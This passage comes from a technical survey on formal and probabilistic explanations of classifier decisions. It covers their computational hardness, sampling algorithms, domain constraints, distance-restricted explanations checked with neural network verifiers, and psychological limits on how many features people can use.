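For circuits and neural networks, even checking a single set of features is a counting problem, because we have to find what share of the matching instances get the same decision. PP is the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for ½ ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether k features are enough is complete for NPᴾᴾ, the class of problems whose solutions we could check efficiently with an oracle for PP. NPᴾᴾ contains Σ₂ᵖ, the class of the corresponding problem for guaranteed explanations.

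Sampling makes checking a set much easier. If we only want to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short by at least 0.01, about 22,000 random instances give the right answer at least two thirds of the time, and repeating the test makes errors rarer. Choosing the set is still hard, as Wäldchen and colleagues prove with a construction that uses the behaviour of AND.

Suppose we want to know whether any setting of 100 variables makes a logical formula true. We replace each variable with the AND of 14 new features, then take the OR of the resulting formula and the AND of a million more features. The instance to explain has every feature equal to 1. Fixing a block of 14 features at 1 makes its variable true, and leaving the block free makes the variable false with probability above 99.99 percent.

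If some setting makes the formula true, fixing the blocks of the variables it sets to true takes at most 1,400 features and preserves the yes with a probability of more than 99 percent. If no setting makes the formula true, only the AND of a million features can produce a yes, and even a set that preserves the decision with a probability of 1 percent must fix at least 999,994 of them. An efficient algorithm that tells these two cases apart would solve SAT.

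Only a very large decision tree can contain an arbitrary formula, and it is easy to tell whether a tree ever outputs yes. Kozachinskiy therefore starts from a different puzzle, which is to set variables so that each of many groups contains exactly one 1. A small tree picks a group at random and tests the variables in it. The best choice of fixed features makes the tree output yes with probability 7/8 if the puzzle has a solution, and slightly less if every setting fails for at least half the groups. If we combine many independent copies of the tree and require nearly 7/8 of them to output yes, the probability of a yes becomes almost 1 in the first case and almost 0 in the second.

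Adding a large AND then gives nearly the same gap for trees as for circuits. Unless SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a decision with a tiny, highly reliable explanation from one where even very unreliable explanations need almost every feature. Accepting errors can make a tree's explanations much shorter, but the greedy covering method's logarithmic guarantee then no longer holds.

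For a single neuron, sorting still identifies the best features. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* scores each feature by the size of its weight, with a plus sign if its value in x favours the decision and a minus sign if it does not. When fair coin flips set the remaining features, fixing the k features with the highest scores preserves the decision with at least as high a probability as fixing any other k. In one of the paper's examples, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5, and the first, fourth and fifth features are on. Fixing the first feature preserves the yes with probability ½. Also fixing the third raises this to 7/8, and adding the fourth makes the yes certain.

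The remaining step is to find where the probability passes δ. Computing these probabilities exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the settings that make a logical formula true. But estimates are enough unless a probability is extremely close to δ. The paper's algorithm therefore replaces δ with a target chosen at random between δ − ε and δ + ε, which is unlikely to be very close to any of the probabilities it has to compare. It then uses binary search, estimating each probability from random samples.

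A lender who needs a probability of at least δ can run the algorithm with a slightly higher target. The running time grows only a little faster than n, but the algorithm needs many samples. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the paper's formula requires more than 100 million samples for each step of the search.

### A guarantee for most instances

Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid the hardness results by giving a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm succeeds on most instances, but not all. They also compare an explanation's size with the average size of the shortest explanation over all instances, instead of with the shortest explanation for the given instance.

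Let A be the average of C(f,x) over all 2ⁿ instances. We choose an error ε, so that δ = 1 − ε, and a failure rate η. For at least a fraction 1 − η of all instances, the algorithm returns a probabilistic explanation whose size is at most a polynomial in A, 1/ε and 1/η, a bound that does not depend on n. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and these same quantities, and it only needs to evaluate the classifier, without knowing how it works.

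The proof compares the classifier with a decision tree. We saw that D(f) ≤ C₀(f) · C₁(f), so a classifier with short explanations for all its decisions has a shallow tree. That result is not enough here, because a few instances may need very long explanations. In 2002, Clifford Smyth proved a version that tolerates exceptions, settling a conjecture by Gábor Tardos. If all but a fraction ε³/30 of the instances have a guaranteed explanation with at most k features, some tree of depth on the order of k²/ε³ agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of the instances.

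We only need the average A to apply Smyth's theorem. At most a fraction ε³/30 of the instances can need more than 30A/ε³ features, since otherwise the average would exceed A. Substituting 30A/ε³ for k gives a tree of depth on the order of A²/ε⁹. As an extreme example, the longest explanation for AND on 100 features has 100 features, but A is almost exactly 1, and a single-leaf tree that always outputs 0 is wrong on only one instance.

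The path of x through an accurate tree is usually a good probabilistic explanation. Suppose the tree disagrees with f on at most a fraction εη/2 of all instances. Then at most a fraction η/2 of instances lie in leaves where the two disagree on more than a fraction ε of the leaf, because otherwise the total disagreement would exceed εη/2. For every instance outside those leaves on which the tree agrees with f, fixing the features on the path preserves the decision with probability at least 1 − ε.

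The tree may be far too large to build, since a tree of depth 100 can have 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. The algorithm therefore works out only the path that x follows. It chooses each feature on the path using noise sensitivity, which is the probability that the decision on a random instance changes when we redraw each feature with some small probability. The algorithm estimates how much fixing each feature would reduce the noise sensitivity on average, adds the feature with the largest reduction, fixes it at its value in x, and repeats. An earlier theorem guarantees that a tree built by this rule is accurate if it is somewhat deeper than the best tree.

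A simpler rule would add the feature that most increases the probability of the same decision. Anchor, a widely used program by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, works this way. It can fail when the classifier is the parity of two features hidden among many, because fixing any one feature leaves the probability at ½, so the two relevant features score no higher than the rest. Noise sensitivity reveals them. If we redraw each feature with probability 0.1, the output changes with probability 0.095. Fixing either relevant feature lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant one has no effect.

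The size bound is too weak for practical use. It grows like A⁶, and with ε and η both at 10 percent, the proof multiplies this by a factor above 10⁵⁰. Still, the theorem shows that an efficient algorithm can find probabilistic explanations for typical decisions, and that their size does not increase with the number of irrelevant features. But it does not guarantee such an explanation for a particular applicant, whose decision may be one of the exceptions.

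### Measured sizes

In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how much shorter explanations become in practice. They used trained decision trees and decision diagrams, treated all values of the free features as equally likely, and found a smallest set for up to 500 instances per dataset. The table gives average sizes from some of these earlier results.

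| Model and dataset | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, spam emails | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Tree, chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Tree, incomes | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Tree, printed letters | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Diagram, lending | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Diagram, tic-tac-toe | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

Accepting a 5 percent chance of error halved the length of explanations for spam but made almost no difference for letters, lending and tic-tac-toe. The researchers also tested naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a score for each feature much as a neuron does. On a dataset of mushrooms, guaranteed explanations averaged 10.7 features. After the researchers shortened those with more than seven features, using δ = 0.95, the average was 5.1.

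The deletion algorithm rarely failed in the tests on trees. At least 96 percent of the locally minimal sets were minimal, and they were nearly always about as short as the smallest ones. Finding a locally minimal set took at most about a hundredth of a second on average, while finding a smallest set took up to 18 seconds. The worst-case results therefore have little bearing on trees of this size, though they could matter for larger models.

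### One set of features for every instance

A global probabilistic explanation is a single set K of features for the whole classifier. Its score is the probability that two random instances get the same decision if they have the same values on K. The score equals the average, over all instances x, of the probability that fixing the features in K to their values in x preserves the decision on x.

As with guaranteed explanations, a global set can need far more features than any single decision. For majority on 101 features, 16 features are enough to explain each decision with δ = 0.95, but a global set needs 100. If a global set K has 100 features, the remaining feature matters only when those 100 are tied, which happens with probability 8 percent. Two random instances that match on K then get different decisions half the time, so the error is 4 percent. With 99 features the error is 6 percent,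 and with 16 it is about 45 percent. To explain a single yes decision, we can choose 16 features that all equal 1, but a set chosen in advance usually contains a mixture of 1s and 0s.

There may also be more than one best set. Here, any 100 of the 101 features are enough. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that the number of minimal global sets can be on the order of 2ⁿ/√n, although there is always exactly one when δ = 1.

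Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, give a formula for the error of K. We write yes as +1 and no as −1, and do the same for the output of parity. The correlation between f and the parity of a set of features is the average of their product over all instances. Let W(K) be the sum of the squared correlations between f and the parities of all subsets of K, including the empty set. Then

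error of K = ½ · (1 − W(K)).

To see why, let m be the average value of f in a group of instances that agree on K. Two random members of the group get different decisions with probability (1 − m²)/2. By Parseval's identity, the average of m² over all groups is W(K). Adding a feature to K can only add squares to W(K), so it never increases the error of a global set.

Koriche and Bounia use the formula to search for the best set of k features. There are 2ⁿ parities, too many to test separately, so their algorithm divides them into those that include the first feature and those that do not, then divides each group by the second feature, and so on. It estimates the sum of the squared correlations in each group from pairs of instances that agree on the features it has not yet considered, and discards the groups whose sum is small. Since all the squares add up to 1, few groups remain at any stage.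 The algorithm then keeps only the features that contribute enough to the correlations it has found, and tries every set of k of them.

With high probability, the resulting set's error is within ε of the smallest error possible with k features. The running time is polynomial in n but grows exponentially with k. Koriche and Bounia prove this for features with several possible values and unequal probabilities, as long as the features are independent.

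They compared their algorithm with a greedy method that repeatedly adds whichever feature most reduces the error. When the classifier was the parity of a few hidden features, their algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs, while the greedy method did so in 7 of 120. On neural networks trained on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy method.

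On the real data, the greedy method took a fraction of a second, and its error was never more than 0.018 above the minimum. The new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes to find sets of five features. With about 60 features, it needs several hours and its guarantee becomes trivial. The experiments also used ε = 0.35, which guarantees little because the error can never exceed ½, so the results were much better than the theorem guarantees.

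Even the best global sets left many decisions unexplained. For a network that classifies loan applicants, the best set of five features had an error of 21.7 percent. That is how often two random applicants who agreed on all five features got different decisions.

### Which distribution?

A common objection to probabilistic explanations is that their guarantee depends on how we draw the free features, and the classifier does not determine this. The fraud screen that raises an alarm when at least one of ten warning signs is present shows how much the choice can matter. With δ = 0.95, the sizes are:

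| Decision | Each sign present half the time | Each sign present 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0 | 1 |
| No alarm | 10 | 5 |

With fair coins, 1,023 of 1,024 instances raise an alarm, so an alarm needs no explanation. When the signs are rare, an alarm is unusual, and one sign explains it. To explain the absence of an alarm, we can leave five signs free, because all five are absent with probability 0.99⁵, or 95.1 percent.

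The choice of distribution also affects what an explanation means to the person who receives it. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* gives the example of a bank customer who is told that 95 percent of applicants with the same short profile would also be rejected. That figure is correct only if the free features vary as they do among real applicants. The paper's algorithm instead assumes that each feature is set by a fair coin flip. Its method of sorting features by score fails when their probabilities differ, because fixing a feature with a large weight gains little if the feature almost always has that value.

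Izza and colleagues found this effect on real data when they ran Anchor on a decision tree for chess endgames, with a target of 95 percent. They measured how often its explanations preserved the decision when all instances were equally likely. When Anchor sampled from the chess data, its explanations averaged 7.9 features and preserved the decision only 69 percent of the time. When it sampled uniformly, they averaged 3.6 features and preserved it 97 percent of the time. The 69 percent figure does not show that Anchor's explanations are poor for real chess positions, because it was measured on a different distribution from the one Anchor sampled.

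One reply is to choose a suitable distribution and state it with the explanation. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) leaves the distribution open in its general definition and uses the uniform one only for its complexity results. We could also draw the free features from past cases, which preserves the relationships between features, but there may be too few cases. If a lender has 1,000 records with 20 evenly spread yes-or-no features, fixing ten features leaves about one matching record on average. An explanation may then seem certain only because no other record matches it.

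Another reply is that much of the theory does not require a uniform distribution. Smyth's theorem holds whenever the features are independent, and Koriche and Bounia's algorithm also works in that case. Blanc and colleagues assume the uniform distribution only because the theorem on building the tree requires it. However, real features are rarely independent, and Koriche and Bounia describe the extension to dependent features as an open challenge.

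A guaranteed explanation avoids most of this problem because it depends only on which instances are possible, not on how probable they are. If every instance has some chance of occurring, a set that reaches δ = 1 under one distribution reaches it under all of them.

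## Limiting the inputs an explanation must cover

Probabilistic explanations can be shorter because they are allowed to fail for some settings of the free features. Another way to shorten explanations is to keep the guarantee absolute but limit the inputs it covers. We might leave out inputs that cannot occur or that differ too much from the instance.

Let A be the set of inputs we keep, including x itself. A set S of features is sufficient within A if every input in A that agrees with x on S gets the same decision as x. For each input in A with the other decision, we can list the features on which it differs from x. S is sufficient within A exactly when it contains a feature from every list, and the counterfactual sets within A are the lists that contain no smaller list. Excluding inputs only removes lists, so a sufficient set stays sufficient and the shortest explanation cannot get longer.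 Excluding an input sometimes replaces a counterfactual set with a larger one that contains it, but any S that contains a feature from the smaller set also contains one from the larger set.

### Impossible inputs

In the loan rule, an applicant who has spent two years with their current employer must have a job, which excludes 8 of the 32 instances. For the applicant with five passes, this constraint removes three of the ten counterfactual sets, those that change the job check but not the two years of employment. The two years of employment now imply a pass on the job check, so together with the clean credit record they are enough to explain the approval, and the shortest explanation falls from three features to two.

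In the worst case, the shortest sufficient explanation still includes three checks. If an applicant passes only the job, credit and debt checks, failing any one of them would lead to a refusal, so the explanation needs all three.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that taking constraints into account never lengthens the shortest explanation, and show that it can shorten it drastically. Suppose a classifier says yes only when all 100 features are 1, and x₁ can be 1 only if every other feature is also 1. Then x₁ = 1 is enough to explain a yes, which would take all 100 features without the constraint. Every input that satisfies the constraint and gets a no has x₁ = 0, so one feature explains those decisions too, and the worst case falls from 100 features to 1.

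Constraints also arise from the way we encode data. Classifiers often receive a category, such as the month, as a one-hot group, a set of yes-or-no features of which exactly one is on. Naming the feature that is on fixes all the others, so an explanation never needs more than one feature from each group. In the extreme case of parity on a one-hot group, every explanation needs all the features without the constraint, but with it the output is always 1, so the explanation is empty.

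One of Gorji and Rubin's examples is a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. It uses 11 variables, five of which are categorical, such as age group. One-hot encoding turns these five into 25 features, for a total of 31. If an explanation only has to cover inputs that satisfy the one-hot constraints, no classifier on these features can need more than 11 of them to explain a decision.

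For one patient, the tree's path has five conditions. If we ignore the constraints, the only abductive explanation has four: the patient is not in age group 6, is not in age group 7, and belongs to particular categories for motor response and pupils. With the constraints, we can name the patient's own age group instead of ruling out the other two, which leaves three conditions.

We can find such explanations with existing software by assigning every impossible input the same decision as the instance. If we assigned them the other decision, the explanation would also have to rule out every impossible input. For the head-injury patient, it would have to include all 25 category features, because changing any one of them alone breaks a one-hot constraint.

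### Redundant explanations

Constraints can create many new explanations, some of them much longer than necessary. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a classifier that outputs its last feature. With 21 features, their constraint requires the last feature to be on exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are on. For the instance where every feature is on, the last feature is the only explanation until the constraint is applied. Any ten of the other features then also form an explanation, which adds 184,756 explanations.

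The shortest explanation still has one feature. But if the deletion algorithm tries to drop the last feature first, it succeeds, and then returns ten of the others. Without the constraint, it would always return the single feature. Excluding inputs can therefore lengthen the explanation an algorithm finds, though it never lengthens the shortest one.

Cooper and Amgoud address this by rejecting an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. The last feature covers every possible input that gets a yes, so this rule rejects the explanations with ten features. It may also reject a shortest explanation. For the head-injury patient, the explanation with four conditions covers five age groups, while the one with three conditions covers only one of them, so the rule rejects the shorter one. Gorji and Rubin return both and let the user choose between brevity and generality.

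The rule also makes explanations harder to find. Checking that a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, but checking that no other explanation covers more is Π₂ᵖ-complete, where Π₂ᵖ is to Σ₂ᵖ as coNP is to NP. We can avoid this difficulty by checking explanations only against a dataset. With m records and n features, finding an abductive explanation then takes time proportional to mn², and applying the coverage rule as well takes time proportional to m²n². For 1,000 records and 20 features, that is about 400,000 steps without the rule and 400 million with it.

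Cooper and Amgoud compare these types using seven desirable properties. Every type in this table has four of them, such as containing no unnecessary feature, and the other three distinguish the types.

| Type of explanation | Never conflicts with an explanation of another decision | No explanation is a special case of another | No two explanations cover the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive, impossible inputs excluded | yes | no | no |
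| Widest coverage, one from each equivalent group | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, checked only on a dataset | no | yes | yes |

The conflict in the last row can arise when a dataset lacks an unusual case. Suppose a classifier labels animals as mammals or non-mammals. On a dataset without a platypus, "it feeds its young on milk" may explain why a mouse is a mammal, and "it lays eggs" may explain why an eagle is not. A platypus fits both explanations, so at least one of them is wrong about it.

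### Inputs near the instance

A distance-restricted explanation covers only the inputs within a distance ε of x. The distance can be the largest change in any one feature or the total of all the changes. In the first case, each free feature may change by up to ε. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, show that the hitting-set description still holds when the counterfactual sets are those that can change the decision within this region.

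If no input within ε gets a different decision, the classifier is robust there, and the empty set is a sufficient explanation. Otherwise, the explanation needs at least one feature. As ε grows, the explanation must cover more inputs, so the length of the shortest one never falls.

The length can rise suddenly as the distance limit grows. Suppose distance is the number of checks that change for the earlier applicant, who fails all 100 checks when approval takes 51 passes. Changing up to 50 checks never leads to approval, so the shortest explanation is empty. When 51 checks can change, the explanation needs 50 features, and it stays at 50 for any higher limit.

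A set of features that is sufficient within one distance of the input may not be sufficient within a larger one. Izza and colleagues give an example with three features, where the input is x = (1, 1, 1) and distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the features. Within distance 1, the inputs that get a different decision are (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5, 0.5). Both change the second feature, so fixing that feature is enough. Within distance 1.5, (−0.5, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −0.5) also get a different decision, so the explanation must fix the first and third features instead.

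The deletion algorithm can return a shorter explanation as ε grows. Suppose a rule uses 100 scores, all 0 for the applicant, and changes its decision when the first score plus half the largest of the others exceeds 0.12. The shortest explanation is the first score alone, whether each score can rise by up to 0.1 or by up to 0.2. At 0.1, changing the decision requires raising the first score and at least one other, so the algorithm may drop the first score and keep the other 99. At 0.2, raising the first score alone can change the decision, but raising all the others cannot, so the algorithm must return only the first score.

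### Checking sufficiency with a verifier

An adversarial example is an input close to x that gets a different decision. A neural network verifier is a program that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows how to use a verifier for each sufficiency check. We fix the features in S at their values in x, let the others vary within ε, and have the verifier search for an input with a different decision. If it proves that there is none, S is sufficient.

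With several classes, the verifier has to rule out every class except the predicted one. For a network that recognises the ten digits, this can take nine queries per check. If the verifier finds an adversarial example for one class, we can stop, because S is not sufficient.

If the verifier runs out of time without an answer, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the feature they were trying to drop. The final set is still sufficient, because the algorithm drops a feature only after proving that the remaining ones are sufficient. But a longer search might have removed more features, so the set is not certain to be irreducible, that is, to contain no feature that could still be dropped.

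The method was tested on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Earlier exact methods could handle only about 20 units. Each explanation required five checks, one per input. The checks took longer for ε = 0.1 than for ε = 0.05 because the verifier had a larger region to search.

Explaining an image's classification takes many more checks, since every pixel is a feature. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, and GTSRB images of traffic signs have 1,024 at the size used here. Izza and colleagues therefore run many checks at once, on up to 60 processor cores. For two of their convolutional networks, dropping one pixel at a time found no explanation within four hours for any of the 25 test images. The parallel method took an average of 74 minutes for traffic signs, returning sets of 174 pixels, and 86 minutes for digits, returning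 sets of 116. The researchers used different values of ε for different networks.

### The order of the pixels

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, measured how much the deletion algorithm's order matters for images. For each pixel, their system, VeriX+, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score when that pixel varies within ε and the others stay fixed. It then tries to drop the pixels with the highest bounds first, because changing them can lower the score least.

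An earlier version of the system ordered pixels by how much the network's confidence changed when a pixel's brightness was set to zero or reversed. The table compares average explanation sizes under that order and the new one. The distance is the largest change in any pixel, as a share of the full brightness range. The times are for the new order.

| Dataset and network | Pixels | ε | Size, earlier order | Size, new order | Seconds |
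|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 784 | 5% | 186.7 | 179.5 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 784 | 5% | 105.7 | 100.8 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 1,024 | 1% | 529.4 | 333.6 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 1,024 | 1% | 569.0 | 355.8 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1,024 | 1% | 588.9 | 465.8 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1,024 | 1% | 664.8 | 553.5 | 371 |

On traffic signs, the new order shortened the explanations by about 37 percent. If the verifier answered every query, no single pixel can be dropped from the longer explanations, so checking that an explanation is irreducible would not have revealed that much shorter ones exist.

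VeriX+ saves time by testing pixels in batches. It tries to free half of the remaining pixels with a single check, and splits that half only if the check fails. For the convolutional network on MNIST, an explanation took an average of 439 seconds with one pixel per check. Testing the pixels in batches, in the same order, and checking the most likely rival classes first reduced this to 46 seconds without changing the explanation's size. Another search method, which adjusts the order as it goes, shortened explanations by less than one more pixel on average and took up to a third longer.

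VeriX+ also works on small transformers. One of them steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and its explanations averaged 91 pixels at ε = 1 percent and took about 400 seconds. Another predicts whether film reviews are positive. For reviews of more than 500 tokens, the explanations averaged 15 tokens, but this average leaves out every explanation with 50 tokens or more. Wu and colleagues say their method does not yet scale to large language models.

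### Simplifying the network before checking it

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to tell us. Their method avoids choosing an order by replacing the network with simple bounds. For each rival class, a linear formula gives an upper limit on how far that class's score can exceed the predicted class's score anywhere within ε.

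Suppose the formula shows that a rival class is at least 10 points behind at x, and that freeing each of five pixels on its own can close the gap by at most 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points respectively. We could free any one of them, but freeing the last two together might close the gap by 11. We can safely free the first three, which together close it by at most 9. With one rival, freeing the pixels with the smallest contributions first always frees the most pixels, just as sorting solves the problem for a single neuron. With nine rivals there are nine limits, and a pixel's contribution may be small for one rival but large for another. Choosing the largest batch is then a knapsack problem, in which we pack as many pixels as possible without exceeding any limit.

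Every set that passes this test is sufficient for the real network, because the formula never underestimates a rival. But the formula may overestimate it, so the set can contain unnecessary pixels even when the bounds do not let us free any more. The method searches for adversarial examples that prove particular pixels necessary, and can then run VeriX+ on the remaining pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter running times than with VeriX+ alone. They also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper image network, on CIFAR-10, where exact methods were too slow.

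In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) simplify the network by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range for each class score that always includes the true score. If the predicted class has the highest score throughout these ranges, the explanation is also sufficient for the original network. If not, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again, and the explanation gets shorter as the network grows.

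Simplifying a network can widen the ranges of its possible scores, so the simplified network can need a longer explanation. In one example, a network has three inputs between 0 and 1, three hidden units, and two classes, which score 15 and 46 on the input (0, 1, 1). If only the first input varies, the scores stay within 15 to 22 and 46 to 55, so fixing the other two inputs is enough to guarantee the decision. Merging the three hidden units widens the ranges to 12 to 28 and 31 to 59. These still do not overlap, so fixing the same two inputs is also enough for the merged network.

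We can go further with the original network and fix only the third input. The ranges are then 8–22 and 37–55, which is still enough, but on the merged network they become 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap. The shortest explanation is actually empty. All the weights are positive, and the second score minus the first works out to 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 19x₃ + 10, which is at least 10 for every allowed input. Calculating the two ranges separately misses this because it allows the first score to be at its highest while the second is at its lowest, so it requires fixing one input on the original network and two on the merged one.

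### What the measured sizes mean

None of these methods proves that it has found a shortest explanation. The table shows what each one does prove, and these guarantees apply only within ε.

| Method | Sufficient | Irreducible | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+, by Wu and colleagues | yes | yes, if the verifier answers every query | no |
| Parallel checks, by Izza and colleagues | yes | yes, if the verifier answers every query | no |
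| Linear bounds, by Boumazouza and colleagues | yes | only for the bounds, unless an exact search follows | no |
| Merged units, by Bassan and colleagues | yes | yes, if refinement finishes and the checks are exact | no |
| Networks trained to select a short set, as in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* | no | no | no |

The networks in the last row select a set of features along with each decision, so they avoid the long search. If a verifier then proves the set sufficient, we only have to try dropping the selected features instead of all n features.

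Any sufficient set is at least as long as the shortest one for the same image and ε. The sufficient sets found for traffic signs average 356 pixels, so the shortest ones average at most 356 pixels and could be far shorter. To prove a lower bound, we would need something like a collection of counterfactual sets that share no pixel.

These averages are also weak evidence about the worst case over all possible inputs. Wu and colleagues used the first 100 test images for each network, and inputs close to a boundary between classes may need much longer explanations. In a separate test on MNIST, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions, 399 for incorrect ones, and even more for images altered to make the network misclassify them. An input exactly on a boundary can need every feature in its explanation, however small ε is, as we saw for the neuron that adds up 100 scores.

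Averages can also mislead in the other direction, because Wu and colleagues leave out images on which the network is robust within ε, and those images have empty explanations. The omission matters most when they compare an ordinary MNIST network with one that has had adversarial training, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. For correct decisions, the average falls from 177 pixels to 128 with adversarial training. But the share of robust images rises from 4 percent to 52.3 percent, and counting those images as zero pixels gives averages of about 170 and 61.

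We cannot compare sizes measured at different values of ε. The shortest length never falls when ε grows, so a smaller ε can shorten the explanation without any change in the network. A smaller ε also makes more images robust, so the average covers a different group. We therefore cannot use the results of 180 pixels for digits at 5 percent and 466 for photographs at 1 percent to judge how much harder photographs are to explain. Using a different measure of distance causes the same problem.

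### Short explanations that say little

A small ε can make an explanation short without making it informative. Unless an input lies exactly on a boundary between decisions, a small enough ε makes its explanation empty, so the decision looks simple. An empty explanation shows that small changes to the input would not alter the decision, but it does not name any feature that led to it.

Even a long explanation may hold for only a tiny fraction of inputs. On MNIST with ε = 5 percent, an average explanation fixes about 180 pixels and leaves 604 free. Each free pixel can take at most a tenth of its possible values, so the guarantee covers at most one part in 10⁶⁰⁴ of the settings of the free pixels. This matters little in itself, since nearly all of those settings look like noise. The more serious problem is that the guarantee also excludes ordinary variations in handwriting, because moving a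 pen stroke slightly can turn a black pixel white, which is 20 times the permitted change.

If a domain constraint is correct, it excludes only inputs that never occur, so every real case that matches the explanation gets the same decision. A distance limit does not guarantee this, because it also excludes inputs that do occur. For example, a lender might explain an approval by the applicant's job and deposit, with a guarantee that covers changes of up to 1 percent in everything else. Another applicant with the same job and deposit but half the income could still be refused.

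One defence is that some applications provide a meaningful ε. If a camera's brightness readings are accurate to within 1 percent, an explanation with ε set to 1 percent identifies pixels that, when held at their exact values, keep the decision the same despite measurement error in all the others. Huang and Marques-Silva say that the choice of ε should depend on how much the explanation is meant to cover, or on how robust the decision needs to be. An explanation limited to nearby inputs addresses a decision's reliability, but someone who asks why they were refused a loan usually wants to know more than that.

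Wu and colleagues argue that allowing unlimited changes can also make explanations less useful, because the resulting sets may be too coarse. An explanation that includes almost every pixel does not show which part of the image matters.

Reporting the length at several distances, as in the earlier table for that neuron, avoids choosing a single ε. A length of zero at a small ε means that small errors in every feature would not change the decision. The length without a distance limit is the number of features needed to guarantee the decision whatever the others are.

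## What the limits mean for explanations people can read

A lender can print an explanation with 50 features, but the applicant may not be able to use it. Researchers who want short explanations often cite a number from psychology for how much people can use. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* credits the psychologist George Miller with the view that more than nine features are probably too many. Koriche and Bounia write that people can process only four or five interacting variables, and that abductive explanations are often too large to be practical. The psychological research behind these figures measured abilities other than using an explanation.

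### What the psychologists measured

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes experiments in which people hear a single tone and say which of several known tones it is. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. They could reliably sort tones into only about six classes, however many tones there were. The limit was about five for loudness and four for saltiness.

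The second kind of experiment tests immediate memory. People who heard a list once could repeat about nine binary digits or five short words in order. A word chosen from a thousand carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, so a memory with a fixed capacity for information would have held far fewer than five words. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of "chunks", or familiar units. In the third kind, people saw a pattern of dots for a fifth of a second and could say how many there were without error if there were no more than five or six.

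The number nine in the literature on explanations is presumably the upper end of Miller's "seven, plus or minus two". Miller did not propose a general law, and at the end of his article he suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Later estimates of the memory limit are lower. In *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, Cowan (2015) puts it at about three items for adults who have to attend to all of them at once. People can repeat seven digits partly because they group and rehearse them, as we split telephone numbers into groups of two to four digits. Psychologists still disagree about whether memory holds a fixed number of items or spreads a limited resource more thinly as items are added.

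The figure of four or five variables comes from research on how many variables people can relate to one another at once, which is a different ability from remembering a list. In 1998, Graeme Halford and colleagues proposed that adults can relate about four. In a later experiment by Halford's group, people interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of each variable depends on the others. They did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five.

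### Reading a written list

Miller objected when others applied the number seven to reading. Edward Tufte's web page *The magical number seven, plus or minus two* reproduces Miller's account of learning that the billboard industry had started using his article. Miller wrote to the industry's journal to correct the record, and says that neither limit has anything to do with "a person's capacity to comprehend printed text".

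An applicant given a written list of 50 failed checks can compare it with the application one line at a time. The explanation joins its conditions with "and", so the applicant can check each line without remembering the others. Working memory therefore does not limit how long such a list can be, although a longer list takes longer to check.

Other tasks are harder to do one line at a time. An applicant may want to know how the 50 checks combine to produce a refusal, or how the explanation differs from someone else's. Halford's limit is more relevant to these tasks. Koriche and Bounia add that k features with c possible values each have cᵏ combinations, so five features with four values each have 1,024. That number matters to someone who wants to understand how the classifier behaves on every combination, but an explanation of one decision gives only one combination.

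A few experiments have tested machine-learning explanations directly on people. In 2018, Menaka Narayanan and colleagues showed online participants a set of rules, an input and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The rules described the preferences and symptoms of fictional aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. More complex explanations took longer to check and left participants less satisfied. In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues also asked participants to predict the recommendation and to say whether a change to the input would alter it. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, with a similar pattern across tasks.

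These experiments support a preference for simple explanations but do not establish a cut-off at seven or nine features. They also used rules that apply to many inputs, whereas an abductive explanation lists facts about one input. An applicant reading such a list has less to work out per line, so the effects may differ in size from those measured.

### Four demands that conflict

Whatever the right maximum is, call it k. We might want a method whose explanations meet four demands:

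- They are short, with at most k features.
- They guarantee the decision on every input that matches them.
- They use the classifier's original features.
- They are available for every decision of every classifier.

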